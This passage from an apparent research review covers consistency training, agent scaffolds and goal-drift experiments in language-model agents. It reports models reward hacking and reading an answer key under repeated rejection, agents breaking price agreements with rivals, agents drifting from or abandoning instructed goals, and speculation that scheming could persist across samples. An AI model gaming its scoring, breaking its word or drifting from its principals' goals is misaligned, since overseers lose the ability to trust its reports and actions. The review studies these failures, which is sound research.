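Next-word prediction doesn't penalize inconsistency. Suppose 70% of people who write in one style assert a claim, but only 30% of those who write in another do. The best predictor of their text will then give the claim a probability of 70% in the first style and 30% in the second. Dragonevskiy shows that more data can't remove this gap, because training never compares the two styles.

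Dragonevskiy first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with this penalty while also training it to answer factual questions. The profit from negations almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs the model became consistent by giving probabilities that did not depend on the truth, such as 50% for every statement. Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements known to be true or false. Over ten runs, the median profit from negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only on the factual questions. The average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116. Factual accuracy was about the same (85% and 83%).

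The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit between formats. The models therefore learned something from the comparison between formats that they had not learned from rewards for accuracy. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, one run in four still lost its factual accuracy. A small follow-up with different penalty weights avoided this.

Another rule for beliefs is that an agent's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to give after seeing more evidence. Suppose the shop agent is 70% sure that a supplier is reliable. It expects a 60% chance that the next delivery will be on time, which would make it 90% sure, and a 40% chance that the delivery will be late, which would make it 40% sure. The average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, so the agent follows the rule. According to Andrews, Kim and colleagues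 (2026) found that language models break this rule, and reduced the violations by fine-tuning the models on a measure of self-consistency.

The penalties that models have trained on so far concern beliefs:

| What the penalty compares | What it aims for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of related statements | One set of probabilities fits all the answers | Trained by Dragonevskiy, on pairs of statements |
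| Probabilities now and after more evidence | The current probability equals the expected later one | Trained by Kim and colleagues |
| Purchases at different prices | One utility function fits all the purchases | Proposed by Andrews |
| Investments that pay off in different circumstances | One set of probabilities and one utility function together fit all the choices | Proposed by Andrews |

### Training a character

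Character training makes a model act as one persona in many situations. Maiya and colleagues (2025) developed an open version based on constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles. Character training uses a character described by the developers as its target, whereas Chua and colleagues' method uses whatever the model already says.

Jhaveri and colleagues used Maiya and colleagues' method to give Gemma 3 27B a joyful character, then tested it in conversations where a user had rejected its answers seven times. Repeated rejection made the original model more likely to break rules, for example by reading an answer key. Character training reduced this increase by 12.5 percentage points, but also made the model worse at correcting its errors. This was a single training run, so another might give a different result.

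A model with a steady manner can be cheerful about anything it is told to do, so the manner alone is not a goal. But developers can also include aims in a character, such as protecting customers' interests. A model that acted on such an aim in every job would have a cross-context goal that its developers had deliberately instilled. Anthropic attempts something similar by using a written constitution to train Claude's values. The result may not last through a long task, however. Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that models drift away from their personas during long conversations and coding sessions.

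### Consistency in pursuit of what?

Andrews warns that a model could pass all of these tests with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. For example, an agent that always spent its whole budget on lamps, whatever they cost, would have a perfect efficiency index even if the shop had never sold a lamp. Andrews therefore intends the penalties to supplement other training.

Africa and Mani tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly. They trained open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The effect depended on the fault across 602 runs. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, fell in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere, fell in 72%. Reliance on misleading patterns in the training data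 fell in half the runs, as it would by chance. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs and usually rose.

Training a model to match its internal activity with and without a cue had some of the largest effects. It reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points, but reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs and raised it by an average of 19 points. Irpan and colleagues had reduced sycophancy with the same method. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to their own models often being sycophantic even without a cue, so that the training carried this sycophancy over to prompts with a cue. When Irpan and colleagues trained against jailbreaks, they used only prompts on which the model's original behaviour was safe, and they warn that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

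Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same from one sample to the next and weakens behaviour that varies. This could explain why sycophancy rose and reward hacking fell, since sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise while reward hacks took many forms. But reward hacking and emergent misalignment also became less common in most runs when the researchers trained each model on one of its own answers per question, without choosing between answers. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on the model's own text. Sycophancy barely changed in that experiment, so its rise under consistency training probably comes from how those methods select or revise answers.

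If an agent pursued an unintended goal in much the same way in every sample, consistency training might strengthen that goal. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be stable across samples in this way, but they didn't test it.

### Whether consistency spreads

Consistency learned on one kind of question sometimes carries over to similar ones. Dragonevskiy tested models on a rule they hadn't been trained on: if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. The guaranteed profit from violations of this rule fell from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015 after training, with a drop in all ten runs. The experiment without the accuracy penalty showed no clear improvement on the rule that two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone. Training Phi-3.5, another model family, also carried over to a new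 way of phrasing negations, with a small loss.

Training against one problem has mixed effects on less similar ones. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem at a time and tested it on four. These included frustration, which Gemma expresses when a user keeps rejecting its answers, and an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply to a harmful request. Lower numbers are better on all four tests.

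| Trained against | Sycophancy, relative to the original model | Disguised harmful requests answered | Frustration, from 0 to 10 | Extra harmful answers when someone else writes the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

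Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not reduce the number of disguised harmful requests this model answered. Training against frustration nearly doubled that number. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone who wants help with a crime. They conclude that consistency training carries over well between problems that need the same correction and can backfire when they need opposite ones. For the same reason, a shop agent that learned to keep helping rude customers might give in more easily to a persistent fraudster.

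## Tool use and agent scaffolds

An agent with tools can lose money if its preferences keep switching back and forth, while a chatbot loses nothing. Suppose the shop agent orders $500 worth of lamps, decides the next day that it would rather stock mugs, returns the lamps for a 10% fee and orders mugs instead. Each switch costs $50, so after four switches the agent has lamps again and $200 less.

Return fees can act as a money pump on an agent that keeps reversing its choices, even if nobody knows its preferences or wants to exploit them. Bales doubted that money pumps matter much in practice because he thought they required someone who did both. The fees would also lower a profit score. In the earlier group of four rollouts, the final balances had a standard deviation of $200, so four reversals would lower a rollout's advantage by about 1.

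Tool environments can also impose budgets and include actions that are hard to undo. In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues' simulated year of shopkeeping, each day has 600 working minutes, and a message to suppliers takes 30 of them. An agent that closes a store can sell the leftover stock for only 10% of what it paid. When money and time are this short, inconsistent trade-offs like the earlier one between a voucher and a refund reduce the agent's profit, so a profit score discourages them.

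As with any outcome reward, this pressure applies only to choices that affect the score. Even then, the agent could avoid return fees without acquiring stable preferences. If it learned never to return stock, it would save the $50 each time, and its preferences could keep changing.

Some reversals also cost too little to affect training. Opening a store in E-Commerce Bench costs ¥500, and an agent can run at most four at once. GPT-5.6 Sol opened nine a year on average, so it must have closed at least five. Five extra setup fees come to ¥2,500, less than 0.2% of its average final assets. Reopening a type of store also resets its reputation to the lowest level, which reduces sales. But the number of openings did not distinguish successful agents from unsuccessful ones, and the model that opened the most stores earned the most. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to the season.

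Comparisons between finished models can't show how training with tools affected their consistency. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same shop tasks, charging return fees to only one, and then look for preference cycles in both. If the copy trained with fees had fewer cycles even in unrelated choices, such as which joke is funnier, the training would have improved its axiom coherence beyond the shop.

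### What a scaffold does

A scaffold decides what the model reads before each action and what happens to its output. On the morning of day 12, a full scaffold for the shop agent might work like this:

1. It puts the written goal, "finish with as much money as possible", at the top of the model's context.
2. It adds the current plan, such as selling the remaining lamps by Friday.
3. It adds notes from a memory file, such as which supplier delivered late.
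4. It replaces the record of the first eleven days with a summary, or deletes the oldest part.
5. It carries out the action the model chooses, or passes part of the work to a helper agent, and returns the result.
6. Before the agent can declare a task finished, a checker compares the result with the goal.

How a scaffold deletes old context affects what an agent can stay consistent about. In E-Commerce Bench, the scaffold starts deleting old exchanges when the record reaches 120,000 tokens and stops once it has freed about 60,000, which happened about 17 times per run. It never deletes the system prompt or the first instruction. The agent can therefore read its goal at every step of the year, but it may lose the price it negotiated in March unless it wrote a note.

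*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that having a plan doesn't ensure that an agent follows it, and that a final check may find a problem only after a lot of wasted work. Gradual drift is especially hard to catch because each action looks reasonable.

### Three routes to a more coherent agent

Scaffolds can lead to more coherent agents in three ways, and only one of them is a training pressure on the model.

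| Route | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold supplies the coherence | What the model reads | The software repeats the goal before every decision. |
| People keep the scaffolds that work | Which software and models people use | The owner drops a scaffold whose shops lost money. |
| Developers train the model inside the scaffold | The model's weights | Rollouts in which the model used its notes well become more likely. |

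MerchantBench measured how much a scaffold can improve an unchanged model's results. Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes, three times each. ReAct gave the model the benchmark's tools and a simple loop. Hermes added planning, memory, reusable skills and the ability to run code. Final net assets were 53.3% higher on average with Hermes. Seven models ended with between 11.5% and 187.8% more than with ReAct, and the eighth, Kimi K2.6, ended with 4.1% less.

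The extra profit did not come from steadier work. Shi and colleagues measured how often each agent used any tool at its scheduled decision times during its least active 30-day period. Across the eight models, this averaged about 43% with ReAct and 39% with Hermes, while the human players never missed a decision. One Kimi K2.6 agent in Hermes had a planner, a memory and a clear objective, but it concluded on day 104 that its store could not recover, and then did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision times.

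An owner who chose by average profit would pick Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, although GPT-5.6 Sol did best with ReAct. Choosing this way can favour a combination in which a good scaffold makes up for an inconsistent model. The winning combination's profits also had a standard deviation equal to 55% of their average, so another three runs could have produced a different winner.

Training a model inside a scaffold may reduce the pressure to develop lasting goals. If the scaffold repeats the goal before every decision, a model that would otherwise forget the goal earns as much reward as one that would remember it. Training then rewards reading the goal and acting on it, which helps goal persistence but puts little pressure on the model to carry the same goal into other jobs. Training in a scaffold that deletes old messages would instead reward good note-taking. Current models have room to improve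 at this. In E-Commerce Bench, only 2.1% of tool calls involved the memory store, and Qwen3.5-Plus wrote no notes in five simulated years.

Developers can also train a supervisor for an agent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* uses reinforcement learning to teach a steering agent to notice when another agent is drifting from its goal and correct it. A system with such a supervisor could stick to its goal better even if the supervised agent were as prone to drift as before.

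### Consistency over a simulated year

Agents in E-Commerce Bench often bought the same item from the same supplier several times, so researchers can check whether they held on to a good price. An agent that pays ¥100, then ¥105, then ¥110 exceeds its lowest earlier price by ¥5 and then by ¥10, while an agent that pays the same prices in the opposite order never exceeds it. Fan and colleagues divided each agent's average excess by the average its own prices would have produced in random order. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher ratio means that the agent tended to lose discounts it had already won.

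Sixteen of the 18 models had a ratio above 1, and the median was 1.37. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92) did better than random order. If an agent refused ¥105 in March and accepted it in June, the reason may be that the scaffold had deleted the March price, though an observer might conclude that the agent's preferences had changed. About a third of the agents' catalogue and supplier searches repeated one from earlier that year.

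By contrast, most agents settled on a shipping rule within a run, but the same model could settle on a different rule the next time. Fast shipping doubled the freight bill and cut returns by a quarter, so every parcel involved the same trade-off. In 72 of the 88 runs with any sales, the agent sent at least 98% of its parcels at the same speed. Yet for nine models, the share sent by fast shipping differed by more than 30 percentage points from one run to another. Apparent goal persistence could likewise come from an aim fixed early in a rollout rather than from a lasting preference.

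An agent can also break its word without changing its goal. In the vending test where Claude Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals, the models could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. An agent steadily pursuing a high balance might make such a proposal and then undercut it.

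### Measuring goal drift

Like METR's time horizons, business simulations don't separate persistence from skill. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a test in which the right action was obvious. Each agent managed an investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every stock served one goal at the expense of the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal but contained no instruction to switch.

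The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget in goal-serving stocks without pressure − share with pressure,

or 0 if the result is negative. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2.

When the goal was stated plainly, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable of the four models, drifted the most from the profit goal, scoring above 0.9. Adding that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions greatly reduced drift. The more capable models may have interpreted the plain instruction as allowing other concerns. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by mentioning pensioners who depended on the fund.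 Preference tuning may therefore have given the models tendencies that competed with their instructions.

In a second test, the agent had instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The longer the profit phase, the more the agents drifted from the new goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase filled more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all its polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps.

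To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then restored the other messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were copying patterns in their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

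If that explanation is right, some apparent goal persistence is repetition. An agent that repeats its earlier behavior will seem committed to its goal until the goal changes, and then it will fail.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the original test on newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its profit goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini without reasoning continued the drift. Models that reasoned first resisted more, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal.

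In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money to match it, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

A model's own history can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt halfway through a run to reverse the goal, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old one. Claude with reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The effect also depends on the task, since most models recovered well from a bad history in a simulated emergency room where the agent only had to rank patients.

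These results matter for scaffolds in which agents hand work to one another. If a cheaper model ran the shop overnight and started pursuing good reviews, a better model that read its full record in the morning might continue to pursue them. However, the models in these experiments received whole message histories, and a short summary that restated the goal might do less harm.

### Sliding into maximising one quantity

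Repetition can also make an agent look as if it has a single overriding goal. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini control very simple simulations for 100 steps, ten times each. In one, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. At every step, it chose how much to add to each, while random changes pushed them up or down. It earned a point for every unit it added and lost ten points for every unit a quantity was off target, once the gap exceeded ten.

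Both models often managed this for a while and then kept adding to one quantity far beyond its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and so on. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above target. It gained 325 points for that step and lost about 110,000.

In another simulation, the model divided ten units per step between two totals, with smaller rewards for adding to a total that was already large. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onward. By the last step, its ten units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 in the other total. The model also received a growing penalty for the imbalance. Telling the models to keep the totals balanced helped but didn't prevent such failures.

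Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the models resemble runaway optimisers, and suggest that training which simply adds up different rewards could encourage this. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the models copy their own recent actions, and this fits more of the evidence. In a third simulation, about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation for most of the run, which did not maximise anything. A text predictor would also naturally continue the sequence 15, 20, 25 and 30. And an agent trying to maximise its reward would not have accepted a loss of 110,000 points.

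The two models are small and old. The published examples were chosen to illustrate failures and come without an overall failure rate. Both models usually succeeded when they had only one quantity to control. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can start to act as if it had one goal partway through a rollout, without any training that rewarded that goal.

### Goals in plain language

Scaffolds may make an agent's goals easier to understand. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, point out that a scaffolded agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each character had a written backstory and a growing list of memories, which a language model used to plan the character's day. One character, Sam Moore, wanted to run in a local election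 and spent the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him, and anyone could learn his goal by reading his file.

They also expect written goals to prevent mistakes like the one the earlier agent made when it kept collecting useless keys. A language agent can read that its goal is to open boxes and work out that spare keys don't help.

This depends on the model following the written goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a future model might have its own goals and use the agent to pursue them. They answer that nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, and that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs. To carry out a long plan, the model would have to store it in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

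The first part of that answer doesn't fit current practice well, because developers now train models to act as agents, and E-Commerce Bench tells the model exactly when the scaffold will delete its messages. A cross-context goal in the weights would also be present every time the scaffold called the model, so it wouldn't need an entry in the memory file. Reading the file could still reveal many of the steps toward that goal. Asking the agent about its goal may also help, since in Arike and colleagues' experiments the models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal at the end of a run.

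### Goals that change during use

A written goal that is accurate at first may not stay accurate. Mallen expects AI systems' motivations to keep changing after training, especially as they get better memories, more ways to communicate with other copies, and more control over their own learning. He compares this with human culture, which has shaped people's aims in ways that natural selection alone can't explain. He thinks today's agents are too unstable for much of this to happen, because their errors tend to build up over very long runs.

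In the shop, the change could start if the agent wrote a note after a bad week that good reviews matter more than sales. It would read the note the next morning, plan accordingly and add more notes that support it. Within a month, it could be pursuing a goal that neither its training nor its owner gave it. The goal would be persistent and easy to read, but the owner would notice it only by continuing to read the file.

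Making the goal impossible to edit would help only partly, because an agent also acts on its beliefs about how to reach that goal. In MerchantBench, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Its objective never changed, but its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. With 83 days left, a Qwen3.7-Max agent stopped filling empty places in its shop because it misremembered day 285 as the end of the year. It corrected the mistake only after the simulation had continued past day 285.
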